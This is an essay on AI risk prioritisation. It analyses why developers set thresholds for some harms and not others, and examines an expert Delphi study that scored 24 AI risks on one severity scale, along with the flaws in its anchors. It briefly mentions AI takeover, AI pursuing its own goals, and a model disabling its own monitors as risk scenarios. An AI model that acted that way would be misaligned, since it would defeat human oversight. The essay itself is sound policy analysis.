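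Identifiable victims clearly helped to raise the priority of psychological harm. Policymakers can't easily dismiss a teenager's death as a matter of taste, or leave a harm to private choice when the person choosing is 14. But manipulation gained a formal threshold with hardly any known victims, while bias still has none, even though it has an identifiable plaintiff in Derek Mobley.

New capability is a better explanation for manipulation, since AI has become more persuasive. But in 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework while Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own, even though both companies were looking at much the same technology.

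Legal pressure on the developer is the explanation that best fits all three cases. It also explains why discrimination, which has been illegal for decades, has had so little effect on these companies. The law applies first to the employer, then perhaps to the seller of the software, and only rarely to the maker of the model. Public anger probably has some of its effect through legal pressure too, because attorneys general are usually elected and choose cases that voters care about.

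Three cases are too few to support a firm conclusion, and OpenAI promised to block launches over model behavior before it faced its first major lawsuit over a death, when embarrassment and user complaints were the more immediate pressure. The principled explanation could also account for the priority of suicide, since the lawsuits may have brought new evidence of severe and irreversible harm. It explains less well why emotional reliance, which is usually neither fatal nor permanent, entered OpenAI's standard tests at the same time as psychosis.

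The Workday case could help settle the matter. If courts extend Judge Lin's reasoning from the seller of hiring software to the developer of the underlying model, and developers then start withholding models that rank applicants unfairly, liability will have changed which models developers release, which a decade of bias measurements did not do.

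## Experts score 24 risks on one severity scale, 2026

Lawsuits and the European code raised soft harms one at a time, so nobody had to compare the severity of a teenager's dependence on a chatbot with that of a cyberattack. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) from MIT and the University of Queensland had 272 experts judge the 24 subdomains of the MIT risk repository, from discrimination to weapons, on a single five-level severity scale. If companies put weapons and loss of control first because those harms are much worse, we would expect the experts to rate them as much more severe than the other risks.

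### How the scoring worked

The team used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers between rounds. The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025. In October and November, they saw the spread of answers, read the comments, and could revise their ratings. Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds.

For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once for "business as usual", where nobody adds safeguards specific to AI, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", where governments and organizations make cost-effective efforts. The team deliberately kept the second description short, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

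An expert's points turn into one score when each level counts as a number from 1 to 5. In the example from MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a risk has a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% of minor, 30% of substantial, 15% of severe and 5% of catastrophic:

(0.20 × 1) + (0.30 × 2) + (0.30 × 3) + (0.15 × 4) + (0.05 × 5) = 2.55

This score is an average of severity levels, which is very different from the expected loss in the argument from stakes. In money, each level from substantial upward starts at least 100 times higher than the one below but adds only one point. Suppose one risk is certain to do substantial harm, which the scale puts at 1 to 99 casualties, and another has an even chance of doing almost nothing or of killing more than a million people. Both score 3.0, although the expected deaths from the second exceed 500,000. The score therefore gives much more weight to likely,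 moderate harms than a count of expected deaths would.

### Three soft risks in the top five

| Risk | Mean severity | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
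| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5% to 10% |

Competitive dynamics is a race in which companies or states release unsafe systems to get ahead. Power centralization means AI concentrates wealth and influence among the people who own it. False information covers systems that mislead people by mistake, while deliberate disinformation has its own category.

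Only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth, so the order within the top five means very little. The first and third risks also overlap. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI helping someone make a bioweapon could belong under either.

MIT's *AI Priority Risk View* sorts the risks by chance of catastrophe by default, which gives a somewhat different list. False information drops out of the top five, while power centralization stays near the top. AI that pursues its own goals has a chance of catastrophe of about 17%. A company that cares only about the worst outcomes would prefer this ranking.

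Discrimination and unequal performance across groups did not make the top five, so neither can have scored above 3.44. Even with pragmatic mitigations, the experts gave every risk in the study, including these two, at least a 5% chance of catastrophe. One expert on discrimination explained a rating of 70% for substantial harm and 30% for severe harm. That rating works out to 3.3, close to the panel's highest score, even though it includes no chance of catastrophe.

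Experts scored all 24 risks lower with mitigations. Their estimated chance of catastrophe fell most for dangerous capabilities, weapons, competitive dynamics and AI pursuing its own goals. This could mean that experts think those risks are easier to reduce, but higher estimates also have more room to fall, and Saeri and colleagues say their study design can't separate the two explanations. The estimated chance of catastrophe stayed above 10% for five risks: dangerous capabilities, weapons, power centralization, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%).

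### What the scale treats as equally bad

These results depend on a table that defines which harms are equally severe. The team adapted it from earlier harm scales. It describes each severity level in ten areas, four of which appear here.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Differential treatment | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None to noticeable bias | None to minor violations |
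| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear to systemic discrimination | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread to institutionalized discrimination | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression to apartheid-like conditions | Authoritarian takeover |
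| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Systemic oppression at global scale | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

The severity scale rates systemic discrimination as "minor", the same level as injuries without deaths. It puts institutionalized discrimination at the same level as 1 to 99 casualties. Some ratings of soft harms are also inconsistent with one another. For example, the scale rates an authoritarian takeover as only severe, but a "total surveillance state" as catastrophic in the privacy column.

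The column on differential treatment has no numbers, so an expert has to distinguish "systemic" from "institutionalized" discrimination without knowing how many people either word implies. The hypothetical hiring tool described earlier, which denies 20,000 people a job each year, could go at level 2 or level 3. But those people lose a total of $300 million a year, which is level 4 under financial loss. MIT FutureTech, the lab behind the study, told experts to use the highest level that applied, so the correct score is 4, but an expert who overlooks the financial loss could choose 2 or 3.

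Moving a single anchor can reorder the list. Suppose the 2.55 in the worked example is the score for discrimination, and all 30 points at level 2 stand for clear to systemic discrimination. Someone who thinks this is as bad as a few deaths would move it up to level 3:

2.55 + (0.30 × 1) = 2.85

A rival risk scoring 2.70 would be ahead before the change and behind after it, even though nobody had changed their mind about what AI will do. The 0.30 shift is six times the gap between first and fifth place in the real ranking. No experiment could show which level is correct, because the question is how bad discrimination is compared with injury and death.

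The scale is also inconsistent for hard harms such as deaths and financial losses. The top of level 3 equates 99 casualties with $100 million, or about $1 million each. The top of level 4 equates a million deaths with $10 billion, or $10,000 each, and at the start of level 5 the figure is $100,000. The dollar value per person therefore varies a hundredfold.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the anchors at a given level might not be equivalent. Authoritarian lock-in, for example, might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. They also suspect that experts can picture the thresholds more easily for security risks than for gradual social changes. Both problems would probably make soft harms score too low.

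In a pilot with six experts, the scale counted financial losses above $10 billion as catastrophic, but some risks already caused more damage than that every year. The team raised the threshold to $100 billion, which fixed this but left a $50 billion loss without a severity level. The team warns that small changes like this could move a risk across the 10% line used in its headline findings.

### Slow harms and old harms count

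Soft risks score so high here partly because the scale has no rule about speed. In their comments, two experts treated about $20 billion a year as the catastrophic level, apparently because five years at that rate adds up to $100 billion. One was writing about false information, and the other, writing about discrimination, doubted that practical measures could keep its cost below that figure. By contrast, California's law requires the harm to come from a single incident, and OpenAI's framework requires it to be instantaneous or irremediable.

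Experts also did not have to ask whether a harm was new. One described a formula that doctors use to estimate how well a patient's kidneys work. Some versions overestimate kidney function in certain groups of patients, so these patients miss out on transplants and more of them die waiting. The expert wondered whether to count all of those deaths, perhaps dozens or hundreds a year, or only the deaths beyond those that would happen with the likely alternative. That alternative is an expensive blood test, which the same patients' insurance might not cover.

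The kidney case involves unequal performance, usually considered a soft harm, but it results in deaths that could be counted. It also shows how much a risk's score depends on the baseline. OpenAI's criteria are based on marginal risk, while Saeri and colleagues asked how likely each level of harm is. An old problem that AI continues at the same rate would score zero under OpenAI's criteria but could score high with the panel. Differences between the panel's ranking and a company's list therefore reflect both disagreement about facts and differences in what people were asked.

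### Who did the scoring

Experts needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI risk or governance to qualify. The team invited people from a database it had compiled, asked them to nominate colleagues, and let others volunteer. Of the 826 invited people whose responses it could track, 163 took part. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America, and only nine people said they worked for a frontier AI company. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may well be more worried than their colleagues.

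Each expert scored severity only for risks they claimed to know about. 100 people were eligible to score discrimination, 84 were eligible to score weapons and cyberattacks, and 34 were eligible to score environmental harm. Asking specialists makes sense, but it meant that the people who scored discrimination and the people who scored weapons were partly different. A gap between the two scores could therefore come from the risks or from the temperaments of the two groups. If the historical explanation is right, rankings follow the backgrounds of those doing the ranking, and this design hides that effect. The data are public, so a researcher could check whether the experts who scored both risks ranked them in the same order as the overall results.

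The probabilities are probably too high. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which subject experts gave extreme events much higher odds than people with a record of accurate forecasting did. Estimates for 2030 from forecasting tournaments ran from 0.01% to 0.35%, although those tournaments set a far higher bar, in one case 800 million deaths. Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. If those risks were independent, at least one catastrophe would be about 85% likely:

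1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

The team warns against this calculation, because one disaster could belong to several categories and the outcomes are likely to be correlated.

Strangely, no risk fell below 5%, even with mitigations. That includes harm to AI systems themselves, which none of the scale's ten areas covers. Experts dividing 100 points among five boxes may put a few in the last box out of caution. If so, the low figures mean little, and a reader can't use "at least 5%" to argue that discrimination is a likely catastrophe. The ranking is more useful than the percentages, though it depends on the anchors.

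### Why overreliance came 8th and 20th

The team also asked all the experts to choose the three risks from the full list that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Loss of consensus reality, where people no longer agree on basic facts, tied with dangerous capabilities at 21.6%. Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, came eighth, compared with 20th on severity.

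Some of that difference comes from who answered. Everyone could name overreliance as a concern, but only people who claimed expertise in it scored its severity. The others may have been reacting to news about teenagers and chatbots when they named it. Saeri and colleagues mention this possibility, and also say that experts may care about things the scale doesn't fully capture.

The second explanation looks strong because the ten areas include property damage and toxic content but not mental health, loneliness or dependence. An expert who expects millions of people to lose the habit of turning to friends has no area in which to record that harm. The expert could count suicides under physical harm, but that would leave out most of what makes overreliance worrying. Harm to AI systems also had no place on the scale, so the team left that risk out of its main charts and asked readers not to treat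 its low scores as a judgment of its severity. Overreliance deserves a similar warning, because a harm can look mild when the scale has no area for it. Bias can look unimportant for a similar reason in a framework designed around attackers.

### Highly ranked risks without thresholds

The leading developers have thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and several other dangerous capabilities. They have none for competitive dynamics, power centralization, environmental harm, unemployment or false information. Google DeepMind and Anthropic do have thresholds for manipulation, but these don't cover false information that a model gives by mistake.

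If the panel is roughly right, severity can't explain these gaps, because three of the omitted risks score about the same as weapons. Difficulty of measurement explains some of them, since no test of a model before release can show who will be rich or powerful in 2030. But it doesn't explain the omission of environmental harm, because a developer can measure the electricity used to train a model far more precisely than it can estimate the chance of a pandemic. False information is also fairly easy to test, at least with questions that have known answers.

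Causation is a better explanation. Unemployment depends on what thousands of employers do, and power centralization depends on markets, laws and politics as well as on technology. Competitive dynamics make other dangers worse. Peter Slattery, a co-author of the study, called them "an instrumental risk that creates other risks", according to Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. A capability threshold applies to one model, and it is hard to see which model a company should hold back when the problem is the speed of its whole industry.

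Still, the race between AI developers does appear in the frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, where a rival's weak safeguards can justify being less strict. Experts scored this race as severe a risk as weapons, but in these frameworks it is grounds for an exception to the rules on weapons.

AI companies also have a conflict of interest over power centralization. A company that took this risk seriously might have to limit its own success, and one expert remarked that "the same entities developing AI are often best positioned to capture its benefits". That is a good reason for someone else to set the limit, and to doubt that companies omit this risk only on principle.

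The panel held developers responsible for soft harms too. On a five-point scale of responsibility, Saeri and colleagues report medians of 4 or 5 for general-purpose AI developers on nearly all 24 risks, with similar ratings for governments and other rule-makers. One expert disagreed about discrimination and thought users should bear more of the blame, arguing that a knife maker liable for stabbings would have to sell blunt knives. The comparison suits an employer who sets out to discriminate, but it is much weaker when a model ranks women lower without the employer asking it to, because the fault is then in the product.

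### Catastrophe by accumulation

Several of the omitted risks could still lead to catastrophe, but slowly. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who had objected to Anthropic's narrow definition of catastrophic risk, distinguishes two kinds of existential risk from AI. A decisive risk leads to one overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine. An accumulative risk builds up as many smaller harms weaken institutions, until they collapse under a shock they would once have survived. On this view, some harms that companies call soft are early stages of a catastrophic risk.

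Saeri and colleagues sketch one such pathway, based on work on "gradual disempowerment" by Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025). In their account, power is spread out today partly because economies and governments need ordinary people's labor, thinking and consent. If employers replace most workers with cheaper AI, strikes achieve little and people with lower incomes matter less as customers. The owners of AI grow richer and spend some of the money on getting rules that suit them, which makes them richer still. Officials who run their departments with AI, and collect most of their taxes from the companies that supply it, need the public's cooperation less. Elections may continue, but the winners have less and less power to change things.

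The last stage could be authoritarian lock-in, which is level 5 on the panel's scale. Most of the earlier stages would score lower, and many are legal. None of them is a single incident, and a model never has to cross a capability threshold.

One objection is that a story like this is too loose to test, because almost any social problem can be the first link in a chain that ends in disaster. If the chain has six links and each has a 70% chance of following from the one before, the chance of the whole chain happening is about 12%. At 50% each, it is under 2%. We have no good way to choose between those figures, and if nothing terrible has happened by 2035, a believer can say that the harm is still accumulating.

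I. J. Good's argument about self-improving machines has the same weakness, yet companies now plan for loss of control. Just as Meta tests for early failures instead of listing catastrophes, governments could watch the early links, such as the share of national income that goes to wages or the share of computing power that the largest companies own. But these numbers also change for reasons unrelated to AI, as the Bank of Korea found with youth employment, so they would be weaker evidence than a test in which a model disables its own monitors.

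This argument is a weaker reason to act on bias than on power centralization. Societies have discriminated for centuries without collapsing, so anyone making the argument would have to explain how unfair hiring leads to collapse. Bias could make people trust institutions less, but that link is as uncertain as the others. The better reason to act on bias is still the harm it does to people now.

The objection about responsibility is harder to answer. Even if everyone accepted the pathway, no single developer could stop it by delaying a model, and Saeri and colleagues warn that when many parties share a responsibility, they might all neglect it. They assign these structural problems more to competition policy and labor protections than to developers' safety teams. In competition law, at least, a threshold can work for a slow, diffuse harm. In many countries, companies planning a merger above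 a certain size must notify the authorities and wait for clearance, even though nobody can prove in advance what damage the merger would do.
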